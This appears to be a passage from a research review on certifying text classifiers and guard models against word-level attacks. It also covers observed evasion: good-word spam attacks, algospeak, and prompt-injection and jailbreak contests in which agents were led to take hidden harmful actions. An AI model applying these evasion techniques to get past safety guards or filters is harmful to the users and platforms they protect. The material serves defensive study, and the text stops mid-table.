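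Huang and colleagues allowed so few changes that they could also check every version of a sentence by brute force. A sentence had at most about 5,100 versions with up to three synonyms, and 1.4 million with up to three typing errors. This gave them the exact robust accuracy, which they compared with accuracy under HotFlip, the gradient-based attack. Each cell of the table lists accuracy under HotFlip first, then the exact robust accuracy.

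| Training | Film reviews, 3 typing errors | Film reviews, 3 synonyms | News topics, 2 typing errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 36.5% / 10.3% | 71.3% / 69.8% | 75.4% / 65.1% |
| Adversarial, using HotFlip | 74.9% / 25.8% | 76.8% / 74.6% | 85.5% / 81.6% |
| On the bound | 73.1% / 73.1% | 77.2% / 76.5% | 87.1% / 87.1% |

Adversarial training looked slightly better than training on the bound for typing errors in film reviews, but its exact robust accuracy was only about a third as high. The adversarially trained network classified 79.0% of the unaltered sentences correctly. Typing errors could make it fail on 53.2% of all sentences, but HotFlip found such errors for only 4.1%. HotFlip therefore missed more than nine in ten of the vulnerable sentences, compared with fewer than four in ten for the ordinary network, which suggests that training against HotFlip had mostly made the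 network resistant to HotFlip itself.

The gap was much smaller for synonyms, partly because there were far fewer versions to search. Training on the bound again lowered clean accuracy, by 1.9 to 5.6 points.

Both methods require the text to keep its length, so they can't handle an attacker who inserts or deletes characters. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) solved this for convolutional networks by calculating the most that a single edit can change the gap between two classes' scores. If the correct class leads by 2.6 and one edit can change this lead by at most 1.1, then two edits can't change the label but three might. The certified radius, the largest number of edits for which the label is guaranteed to stay the same, is therefore 2.

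This method takes a single pass through the network, but it certifies few texts against more than one edit. On news topic classification, Abad Rocamora and colleagues certified 38.8% of texts against one edit and 13.9% against two. They calculate the limit for the whole network by multiplying the limits for its layers, so an overestimate in any layer inflates the final limit.

### Why the ranges grow in deep networks

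Huang and colleagues used shallow networks and expected the bounds to loosen as layers were added. Each layer starts from the box that the previous layer produced, including all the impossible combinations in it, and usually adds more. If every layer made the range twice as wide as it should be, a 12-layer network like the standard BERT would have a range 4,096 times too wide.

Attention makes this worse in transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most current language models. To calculate how much one word influences another, the network multiplies numbers calculated from both words, and all of these numbers can be uncertain. Suppose two factors are always equal and can be anything from −1 to 2. Their product is a square, so it lies between 0 and 4, but interval arithmetic treats the factors as independent and gives a range from −2 to 4.

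The attention scores then go through softmax, where the same problem arises. If two words have scores between 0 and 1 that are always equal, each word's share of the attention is exactly 50%. The interval calculation allows one score to be 1 while the other is 0, so it gives each share a range from 27% to 73%.

The bounds can be too loose to be useful even in a network with two layers. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured this looseness in small networks that read text in sequence. They compared the calculated loss of margin under tiny changes to the word vectors with an estimate of the true loss. After ordinary training, the calculated loss was between about 500 and 178,000 times the estimate. After training on the bound, it was about twice the estimate.

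Interval bounds are hard to use for certifying an existing language model, because they give useful results mainly for networks trained to have narrow ranges, and developers don't normally train language models this way. When Xie and Alanwar tested their ordinary networks on synonym substitution, they couldn't certify a single film review, although accuracy under attack was as high as about 50%. Each network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere between zero and its accuracy under attack.

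### Growth bounds

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit how steeply a network's outputs can change, instead of passing boxes through it. Their growth bound matrix *M* contains, for each output *i* and input *j*, a number that the slope of that output with respect to that input never exceeds. If each input changes by *δ<sub>j</sub>*, then

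$$\big|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)\big|\;\le\;\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

For example, if the slopes are at most 0.5 and 2 and the inputs change by 0.2 and 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Bouri and Saoud add the sum of the entries in *M* to the training loss, which pushes the network towards gentler slopes. They derive the matrix for convolutional networks, LSTMs and S4, a newer design for long sequences. With their method, an epoch of LSTM training (one pass through the data) took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes with interval bounds.

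Training this way did not reduce clean accuracy. A convolutional network classified 90.2% of film reviews correctly, compared with 89.7% after ordinary training and 81.7% after training on interval bounds. Bouri and Saoud also report 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on film reviews, but this is the network's accuracy under PSO, one of the word-replacement attacks, so it is an upper bound on robust accuracy, not a guarantee. Under another attack, PWWS, accuracy was 76.3% for the convolutional network and 76.8% for the LSTM.

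The inequality is valid and could produce certificates, but for an LSTM it covers only one step of the calculation. Replacing a word early in a review changes the network's memory at every later step, so a proof for the whole review would also have to bound all those changes.

Bouri and Saoud also tested their method with BERT, and accuracy under TextFooler rose from 10.3% to 90.6%. They used BERT to supply word vectors to a smaller network and derived the matrix only for that network. Replacing one word can change the vectors BERT produces for all the other words, and the matrix doesn't bound those changes.

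The successor from June 2026, *S-GBT*, covers only LSTMs and convolutional networks. It also limits curvature, which is how quickly the slopes themselves change, and adds a second term to the bound:

$$\big|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)\big|\;\le\;\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|+\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}\,|\delta_j|\,|\delta_k|$$

The numbers *T<sub>ijk</sub>* limit the curvature. The bound that includes them is a weaker certificate than the 2025 version, because the matrix *M* already limits the slopes everywhere. The first term is therefore enough, and adding a second can only widen the range. Penalising curvature during training might still make a network harder to attack.

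*S-GBT* reports 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for a convolutional network that sorts questions by topic, 23.4 points more than the 2025 method. This too is accuracy under PSO, and it counts only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. Clean accuracy was 63.3%, so the network was right under attack on about 57% of all texts. The 2025 method's 67.3% was measured on texts drawn at random from the test set, including those the network got wrong before the attack. When both methods are measured this way, the newer one does about ten points worse. With the same correction, it does worse than the 2025 method on both datasets, for both types of network and under all three attacks.

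### Verifying transformers

Sun and Ruan (2023), in *TextVerifier*, avoid bounding a transformer's calculations because they consider interval bounds too loose for large networks such as BERT. Their program instead tries every replacement of one word, then every combination of two, and so on until it finds one that changes the label. If no combination of up to two replacements changes the label, the text is safe against two replacements. The proof is exact and works for any classifier, but because the program checks every combination, it can cover only a few changes.

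Others have looked for tighter bounds on attention. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage". Their method, BuFFeT, improves the bound on a product of two uncertain numbers, *q* and *k*. Earlier work bounded the product from above with a single flat surface. For example, if both numbers lie between 0 and 2, the product is at most 2*q* and also at most 2*k*. When *q* is 2 and *k* is 0, the product is 0, but the first bound gives 4 and the second gives 0. When *q* is 0 and *k* is 2, the two bounds swap values.

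Using the smaller of the two everywhere would be best, but the number of surfaces to track would grow exponentially through the network. Liu and colleagues write the smaller value with a ReLU function and apply existing methods for bounding ReLU. They ran 1,400 verification tasks on ten sentiment classifiers, including versions of TinyBERT (a compressed BERT), and got tighter results than the best earlier method on most of them.

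These proofs cover a small region around the vectors of selected words rather than a list of synonyms, so they don't cover a synonym whose vector lies outside that region.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, present a method that calculates the exact worst case for softmax using only a separate range for each attention score. They prove that no method with only this information can do better. In a synthetic test, the method still certified only 18% of cases with four tokens, 5% with eight and none with 32 or more. To certify more, a verifier would have to track how the scores vary together.

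The method can still work when inputs have more tokens. On images of handwritten zeros and ones, each split into 49 patches, it raised the certified share from 46.5% to 92.5%. But on all ten digits, with the same limit on pixel changes, it certified 1.2%, even though each image had only 16 patches. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi did not test text models.

Xie and Alanwar used the bound to train networks that have no attention. These networks, including Mamba, keep a running memory of fixed size, so they can read a text of any length. The attacker could replace words in a film review with synonyms, and could also put any number of copies of a neutral passage before the review, with different synonyms in each copy.

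Training only on short texts left a loophole, because a network could make its memory change so slowly that short texts barely affected it while long texts still could. Xie and Alanwar therefore trained with a bound that holds for any number of copies. With a limit on how long the memory lasts, the minGRU network reached 83.7% clean accuracy and had certificates of this kind for 72.2% of reviews. Mamba fell below 78% clean accuracy in two of three training runs.

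Part of this robustness came from the networks losing information about earlier text. When 4,096 words of neutral text followed a review, the certified networks with this memory limit retained no detectable trace of the review. That may be acceptable for a classifier that receives the review at the end of its input, but not for a model that has to use an instruction from the start of a long document.

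These networks had two layers, each 64 numbers wide, which made them far smaller than even BERT, and they were not pretrained on general text. The certificates also assume exact arithmetic, while deployed networks round their numbers.

A chat model poses a further difficulty because it produces text instead of a label. Jia and colleagues left open whether interval bounds could give useful guarantees for tasks such as translation. For a guard model, a bound on the label would be enough, but the model would still need to be small or specially trained. Work on larger models therefore tends to use statistical guarantees, some based on random changes to the input.

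## Proofs of robustness by random changes to the input

Interval bounds require access to a network's parameters and rarely give useful results for large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids both problems because it uses only the classifier's outputs. A program makes many copies of a text, changes each at random, for example by hiding most of the words, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then outputs the label that gets the most votes. If that label wins by a large enough margin, a short calculation proves that changing a few words of the original text can't change the output.

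Researchers first developed the method for images, adding random noise to the pixels. Hauser and colleagues' defence, which randomly reworded each text, used a similar idea without a proof. The proof applies to the vote rather than to the underlying classifier, so a service has the guarantee only if it classifies every text by voting.

### A vote on partly hidden texts

Suppose a classifier reads only four randomly chosen words of a 20-word review. There are 4,845 ways to choose the four words, and the classifier correctly labels the review negative for 90% of them.

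An attacker now replaces two of the words. In 3,060 of the 4,845 choices, or about 63%, neither altered word is visible, so the classifier's input and answer stay the same. In the other 37%, at least one altered word is visible. In the worst case, the classifier labelled all of those copies correctly before and gets them all wrong now. The share of negative votes then falls by 37 points, from 90% to 53%. That is still a majority, so replacing any two words with any others cannot change the result.

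With three altered words, the chance that they all stay hidden is 49%. The vote could fall by 51 points, to 39%, so the proof fails. The certified radius for this review is therefore two words.

For a text of *n* words with *k* visible and *d* altered, the general rule is

$$g(x')\;\ge\;g(x)-\left[1-\binom{n-d}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where *g* is the share of copies that get the right label. Hiding more words strengthens the proof but makes the text harder to classify. If ten of the 20 words were visible, two altered words would both stay hidden only 24% of the time, and even a unanimous vote would not give a certificate. If only one word were visible, they would stay hidden 90% of the time, but a single word seldom reveals what a reviewer thought.

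A computer could try all 4,845 choices for this review, but a 200-word text with 20 visible words has more than 10<sup>27</sup>, so the program draws a random sample of copies. A lucky sample could make the majority look bigger than it is, so the program uses a cautious lower limit instead of the observed share. If 90 of 100 copies get the right label, the true share is above about 81% with 99% confidence. Subtracting 37 points leaves 44%, so the certificate for two words fails. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the right label, the limit rises to nearly 88% and the certificate just holds. Each certificate still has a small chance of being wrong, up to 1% in this example.

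### Random synonyms

Masking can't protect against an attacker who replaces every word, because every visible word could be altered. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) handles this case for attackers who must choose from a list of synonyms. It replaces each word with one picked at random from a pool of up to 100 related words, including the word itself. If the attacker changes "film" to "movie", the new word's pool contains mostly the same words, so random copies of the original and altered texts look much alike.

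The proof depends on how much the pools overlap. Suppose that only two words in a text have synonyms with different pools, and that in the worst case these pools share 90% and 80% of their words with the originals. The overlap for the whole text is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so each label's share of the vote can change by at most 28 points. The right label might lose 28 points while the runner-up gains 28, so the right label needs a lead of more than 56 points. In general, the condition is

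$$g(x,y)-g(x,y_B)\;>\;2\Big(1-\prod_i q_i\Big)$$

where *y* is the right label, *y<sub>B</sub>* is the runner-up, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the smallest overlap between the pool for word *i* and the pool for any of its synonyms.

This product would shrink quickly in a long review if every swap changed the pool. But when a group of linked synonyms has at most 100 words, all its members share the same pool, so swapping one for another does not weaken the proof.

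Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of film reviews with BERT, using 5,000 random copies of each. An ordinary BERT labelled 91% of unaltered reviews correctly, but only 20.1% under the TextFooler attack. With a convolutional network, their method certified 81.2% of the reviews, compared with 79.7% for Jia and colleagues' interval bounds on the same synonym list. On Amazon product reviews with five possible ratings, their method certified only 24.9% and the interval bounds only 14.0%.

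The size of the pools matters a great deal, as these results for film reviews and the convolutional network show:

| Maximum pool size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 words | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 words | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 words | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 words | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Small pools of replacement words overlap too little for a strong proof, but very large ones fill the random copies with words that have little to do with the original, so the classifier makes more mistakes.

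### Random noise inside the network

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) combines random changes with interval bounds in a method called semantic smoothing. A small encoder network first turns the text into numbers. Because the encoder is shallow, interval bounds can give a useful limit on how far any allowed synonyms could move its output. The program then adds random noise to this output many times, runs BERT on each noisy version and takes a vote.

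If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the right label gets a share *p* of the votes, no shift in the encoder's output smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can overturn the result. The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With *σ* = 1 and 90% of the votes, *R* is 1.28. If synonyms can move the output by at most 1.1, the text gets a certificate, but if they might move it by 1.5, it doesn't.

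Zhao and colleagues certified 76.45% of film reviews and 90.58% of business reviews, using 30,000 noisy versions of each text. Accuracy under a synonym attack was 78.3% and 91.7%, so the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy are less than two percentage points apart. But the developer has to train the encoder and BERT to work together, so the method can't simply be added to a commercial model whose parameters are secret.

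In the same experiment, SAFER certified 69.2% of film reviews, compared with the 87.35% originally reported. Zhao and colleagues used Jia and colleagues' synonym table, which they describe as more complicated than SAFER's, and required 99.9% confidence instead of 99%. They argue that SAFER's random replacements link many unrelated words. In one comparison, making those replacements more random lowered SAFER's clean accuracy from 96% to 82%.

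### Reordering, inserting and deleting words

In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) extended certificates to cover reordering, insertions and deletions. Their program shuffles the words to protect against all three. It also adds noise to the words' vectors for insertions and blanks out some words for deletions. For synonyms, it picks close matches more often than distant ones.

Each kind of change has its own certified radius. For reordering, the radius is the total number of places that words may move:

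$$R=\lambda\,(p_A-p_B)$$

Here *λ* measures how widely the program shuffles the words, and *p<sub>A</sub>* and *p<sub>B</sub>* are the vote shares of the two leading labels. With *λ* = 100 and a vote of 95% to 5%, the radius is 90 places. Swapping two words ten places apart uses 20 of them.

Zhang and colleagues used 100,000 randomly changed copies of each text. With BERT and the smallest random changes, they report certified accuracy on film reviews of 89.6% for synonyms, 92.2% for reordering, 90.8% for insertions and 91.4% for deletions. An ordinary BERT scored 91.5% on unaltered reviews, so the certificates seem to involve almost no loss of accuracy. But they give these figures without saying how many changes the certificates cover. In separate results, certified accuracy fell as the radius grew and then dropped abruptly to zero.

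The table compares certified accuracy against synonyms for three methods, all using BERT on film reviews.

| Test | SAFER | Semantic smoothing | Text-CRS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ye and colleagues | 87.4% | – | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | 69.2% | 76.5% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, low noise | 86.4% | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, high noise | 75.8% | 84.0% | 78.8% |

SAFER's score varies by 18 points between tests, and whether it beats semantic smoothing depends on the synonym list and the amount of noise. With high noise, semantic smoothing certified more of the film reviews than Zhang and colleagues' method, although they say theirs did best in every setting.

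*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, November 2025) raises a more basic problem with Text-CRS, which measures changes partly by distances between word vectors. The paper reports that such certificates typically don't cover even a single edit. A person can insert any word, including one whose vector is far from those it displaces. AdaptDel instead counts edits directly, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

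AdaptDel makes random copies of a text by deleting many of its tokens. This also protects against insertions, because deletion can turn the original and the altered text into the same shorter text. Suppose AdaptDel deletes each token with a 90% chance, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of the copies made from the original text. If an attacker inserts five tokens, a random copy loses all five 59% of the time. Those copies look just like copies of the original, so 95% of them get the right label. The right label therefore gets at least 0.59 × 95%, or 56%, of the votes.

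Earlier methods used the same deletion rate for every text, but a long text can lose a larger share of its tokens and remain recognisable. AdaptDel therefore deletes a larger share of the tokens in longer texts. If the classifier needs only 20 tokens, AdaptDel can delete 90% of a 200-token text and 98% of a 1,000-token one. If ten tokens had been replaced, all ten would be deleted 35% of the time at the lower rate and 82% of the time at the higher one. The proof has to account for insertions and deletions changing the text's length, and so its deletion rate.

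Huang and colleagues tested AdaptDel with RoBERTa on business reviews, film reviews, spam emails and unreliable news, using 4,000 copies of each text for the certificates. They compared it with deletion at a fixed rate and with RanMASK (Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a masking method that covers only replacements. AdaptDel and a version with tuned deletion rates increased the average certified radius by more than 50%, and their clean accuracy was at most two points lower than the older methods'.

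They also report that the number of texts covered by a typical certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. The improvement is smaller than it sounds, because four or five more edits could account for all of it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 20 million ways to insert or replace one token in a 200-token text, and each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by millions.

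The table sets out what each method covers and how much sampling it needs.

| Method | Changes covered | Model | Random copies per text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFER | Any number of listed synonyms | BERT | 5,000 |
| Semantic smoothing | Any number of listed synonyms | BERT with a trained encoder | 30,000 |
| Text-CRS | Synonyms, reordering, insertions and deletions, each within its own radius | BERT | 100,000 |
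| RanMASK | A limited number of replacements with any token | RoBERTa | 4,000 |
| AdaptDel | A limited number of insertions, deletions and replacements | RoBERTa | 4,000 |

### Certificates for safety detectors

Chen and colleagues applied the idea to much larger models. They prompted GPT-4o and three smaller chat models to act as guard models. In their method, each token has a 10% chance of being replaced by either a mask or a random token. A diffusion language model then tries to repair the text before it goes to the guard model. They certified 50 harmful requests, using a million randomly altered copies of each.

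The table shows how many tokens, on average, an attacker could replace with any others without getting a request past the guard.

| Guard | Masked tokens | Random tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama 2 | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3 | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

These guards flag a request even if only a small minority of its masked copies look unsafe. With a 10% masking rate, two altered tokens are both hidden in only 1% of the copies. Even if the guard rated every copy of the original request unsafe, the proof could guarantee the same rating for only 1% of the copies of the altered request. Chen and colleagues therefore made the guard flag a request if at least 0.0046% of its copies, or 46 in a million, look unsafe.

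Such a sensitive guard could easily raise false alarms. Chen and colleagues made 100,000 random copies of each of a set of harmless prompts and set the threshold at a level consistent with no copies being rated unsafe. They checked the threshold on the same prompts, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests is unknown. Raising the threshold soon removes the guarantee. Across three of the models with masking, the average radius fell from 1.64 tokens to 0.89 at a threshold of 1%, and to zero at 10%.

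The low threshold also means that running the guard requires a lot of computation. If 46 in a million copies of a request look unsafe, a service needs to check about 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one. The full set of certification experiments took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors.

### The knapsack calculation

Chen and colleagues treat finding the worst case as a knapsack problem, which involves choosing which items to pack under a weight limit. The items are all the random copies the program could produce. Each item's weight is its probability when the program starts from the original request, and its value is its probability when the program starts from the altered one.

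The proof uses only one fact about the guard, the share of the original's copies that it flags. It assumes the worst guard consistent with this share, which is the one that flags the fewest copies of the altered request. The copies this guard flags have exactly the required total weight and the lowest possible total value. To find them, we select the copies with the lowest ratio of value to weight first, until we reach the required weight.

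In the 20-word review, 37% of the original's copies show at least one of the two altered words, and the altered text can't produce these copies. In the worst case, a classifier that is right on 90% of the original's copies is right on all of that 37%. The remaining 53% must come from copies that both texts produce equally often, so the right label keeps at least 53% of the votes on the altered text, as before.

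Chen and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee more from this share alone. Better certificates for the same random changes would therefore need more information about the model, such as a limit on how sharply its answers can change. For the same vote, random replacement gives a guarantee at least as strong as masking does, but the difference is small with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

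A second setting, meant to resemble attacks that add text to the end of a request, left the first ten tokens unchanged, appended padding, and gave each later token a 25% chance of being replaced. The average radius for Llama 3 was 6.41 tokens. This radius counts replacements within the later part of the request and the padding, so an attacker who adds six tokens might still get past the guard.

### Threats outside the certificate

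SAFER and semantic smoothing depend on synonym lists, so a bad synonym can still make them certify a wrong answer. The lists can also omit words an attacker would use. Ye and colleagues leave attacks that use unlisted words to future work.

Masking and deletion don't need a synonym list, but their certificates treat every replacement as equally large. Changing "dull" to "brilliant" counts as one token toward the certified radius, the same as changing it to "boring". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for preserving meaning.

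A certificate is useful only up to the number of changes a request can take and still be harmful. Chen and colleagues estimated how many tokens someone could change in each harmful request before it might stop being harmful. On average, a request stayed harmful after any 2.12 changes, so GPT-4o's radius of 2.02 is already close to the limit. When GPT-4o repaired masked requests for a Llama 3 guard, the average radius rose to 2.76, above the 2.12 average. GPT-4o can restore a harmful request from context even after the words that made it harmful are gone, so the guard may keep flagging a text that is now harmless.

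Real attackers often change far more than two tokens. The spam attack on GPT-4o described earlier rewrote whole messages, and a certificate for small edits does not protect against that. Chen and colleagues note that their certificates don't cover insertions, deletions or long hand-written jailbreaks. Random changes can also weaken a model against such jailbreaks. In one test, they gave Vicuna a prompt with several examples that encouraged it to answer harmful requests. It refused 66% of the requests without a defence, but only 16% when their program randomly replaced tokens and repaired the text.

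A large radius can also come from ignoring part of the input. In the setting with added text, if the program replaced every token after the first ten, nothing an attacker added could affect the vote, so the radius would be infinite. But the guard would miss a harmful request that followed a harmless opening. It would also keep flagging "tell me how to make a bomb" even if the user added "Do not answer this", although Chen and colleagues think that addition could reasonably make the request benign.

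In these experiments, the researchers counted only certificates for correct answers, which a moderation service can't do because it doesn't know the right labels. If its classifier confidently mistakes a scam for an ordinary message, the vote will be lopsided and the scam will get a certificate too. That certificate means only that small changes to the message won't alter the wrong label.

### From labels to free text

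A chat model's answers to randomly changed copies of a request will rarely be identical, so there is no obvious way to take a vote. Chen and colleagues suggest certifying that the model won't begin its answer with "sure", since many jailbreaks are designed to make it do so. An attacker could get around this by aiming for a different opening.

A more general approach uses a judge to label each answer safe or unsafe and then certifies the share of safe answers, so the guarantee is limited by the judge's accuracy.

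The low threshold that works for a guard is also of little use for free-form answers. With a 25% masking rate and two altered tokens, the proof can guarantee at most 6% of the votes. A guard can be set to block a request when 6% of the request's copies look unsafe, but a guarantee that a chat model will answer safely at least 6% of the time is worthless. Chen and colleagues therefore certify guards in their experiments and leave free-form answers for later work.

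### Guarantees that later attacks can't overturn

Despite these limits, certificates have the advantage that their guarantees don't depend on which attacks are known. Stronger attacks broke most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, but if a certificate correctly shows that replacing any two tokens can't get a request past a guard, a better search won't find a two-token replacement that does.

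A certificate has an advantage over a low attack success rate, but it applies only to the changes it covers. Attackers who can rewrite the whole request can make changes it doesn't cover. A certificate is therefore most useful when something else keeps the changes small. For example, someone reposting a pirated document has to leave most of the text intact so that people will still want to read it.

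## What is observed in deployed systems

Spammers were changing words to get past filters more than a decade before TextFooler. Once filters learned that "Viagra" mostly appears in spam, spammers started spelling it with other characters. They also added words that filters had learned to associate with legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, call such additions a good word attack and describe it as one of the most common techniques of the time.

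### Good words in spam

Many spam filters of that period added up a weight for every word in a message. In a naive Bayes filter, the total is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(X_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(X_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

where *X<sub>i</sub>* records whether word *i* appears. A word that is more common in legitimate mail than in spam has a negative weight, so adding it lowers the total. The filter blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold. Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message was one unit above the threshold. A word with a weight of −0.01 then covers 1% of the distance, and any list of words whose weights add up to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through.

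A naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter were trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The maximum-entropy filter uses the same sum as naive Bayes but learns its weights differently. The table shows how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages needed to find those words in brackets.

| How the spammer finds words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
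| --- | --- | --- |
| Educated guesses | 112 words (0) | 149 words (0) |
| Testing, keeping any word that helps | 59 words (3,083) | 20 words (4,262) |
| Testing, keeping the best words | 29 words (61,982) | 9 words (68,987) |

Adding random dictionary words to spam did not help it get past filters, because so much spam already contained them that they made a message look more like spam. Without an attack, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter, but a spammer who could send test messages needed far fewer words to defeat it. Whether such testing is worthwhile depends on the scale of the spamming. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million through, but 10,000 too many for a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts.

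Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining to be an effective defence. Good words found by testing cut the spam the filters blocked by between 63% and more than 99%. After retraining on altered spam, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack, or slightly more. But Lowd and Meek tested the retrained filters against the same word lists, and wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that retraining is faster than finding new ones. Retraining also gives spammers a way to damage the filter. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a filter that mistook more legitimate mail for spam after misleading messages had entered its training data.

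Lowd and Meek used real messages in this experiment but added the words themselves, so their figures show what spammers could have achieved in 2004, not how much spam they actually got through.

### Coded words on social platforms

Social media users change words to avoid moderation, a practice that researchers call algospeak. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), a study of New Zealand dialects online, gives examples from earlier research on TikTok, such as "leg booty community" for "LGBT community" and "str8" for "straight". The posts may be harmless. If a filter wrongly suppresses ordinary posts about LGBT people, users can avoid that error with a coded word.

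Some users write "leg booty" to mean "LGBT". No dictionary lists the two as synonyms, and an attack like TextFooler would never propose the substitution, but readers understand it because they have learned the code from other users. Thousands of people can use the same coded word, whereas an attack program tailors its replacements to one text and one model. Such wide use also makes the word easier for a platform to notice and ban.

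Bans then lead users to invent new codes. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes this cycle in videos that promote eating disorders. Users respell banned terms, then turn to images and sounds that only group members recognise. Innocuous content can also acquire a harmful meaning after a cultural event. A filter trained before the event can't have learned this meaning, however well it handles synonyms.

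*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (May 2026) reports, from a study with seven language models and 700 coded examples of COVID-19 misinformation, that heavier coding made the misinformation harder to detect but also harder to understand. The study used language models in place of human readers, though, and a community that uses a code every day may understand it when a model can't.

These three studies show that people adapt their vocabulary to moderation, but none measures how many posts contain coded words or how many of those posts a platform's own filter misses.

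### Public contests against current models

Public contests provide much larger numbers for chat models and agents. The security firm Gray Swan runs an online arena where people compete for money to make models break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reproduces one attempt in which a user got an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records.

In a later contest in the same arena, 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). An attempt usually counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of this. In all, 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

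The success rate per attempt makes the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, look more robust than it is. Participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model also grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas. The 272,000 attempts include many that participants abandoned after seeing the agent's response. Participants asked for a verdict on only a quarter of the attempts, and about 13% of that quarter succeeded.

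Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would have to find out or guess both. However, participants could not continue an attack over several turns. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to fool.

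The researchers also ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks collected on a weak model are therefore a poor test of a strong one, as was also the case with the reviews altered to fool BERT.

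### The effort needed to break safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a category of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts broke the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

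This is a large improvement, but it comes from two systems in one of the best-defended categories. The institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of its researchers, gives times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and reports that models with publicly available parameters were about 15 times easier to break. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Using data from a public contest, the institute found that a model's score on hard science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributes the differences in robustness mainly to how much work developers put into their defences.

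Expert testers were still breaking new models in 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test.

The nonprofit FAR.AI measures effort in money. In July 2026 it tested four models with a program that combines known jailbreak techniques, and estimated what an attacker using the program would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. To qualify, a jailbreak had to work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a category. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the results were:

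| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all categories, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, probably above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, probably above $14,000 |

These estimates assume a low-effort attacker who already has FAR.AI's program. For some models, a skilled attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI acknowledges that its failed search doesn't prove that the two strongest models are secure. The comparison between models is more informative because all four faced the same attacks. If one model refuses a request, someone can try another, so the weakest widely available model may matter more than the average.

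### What developers publish

Developers publish some of their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards give attack success rates for prompt injection in some detail. The table shows three results with and without the additional safeguards around the model.

| Model | Setting and measure | Model alone | With safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Browser extension, per attempt | 8.0% | 1.4% |
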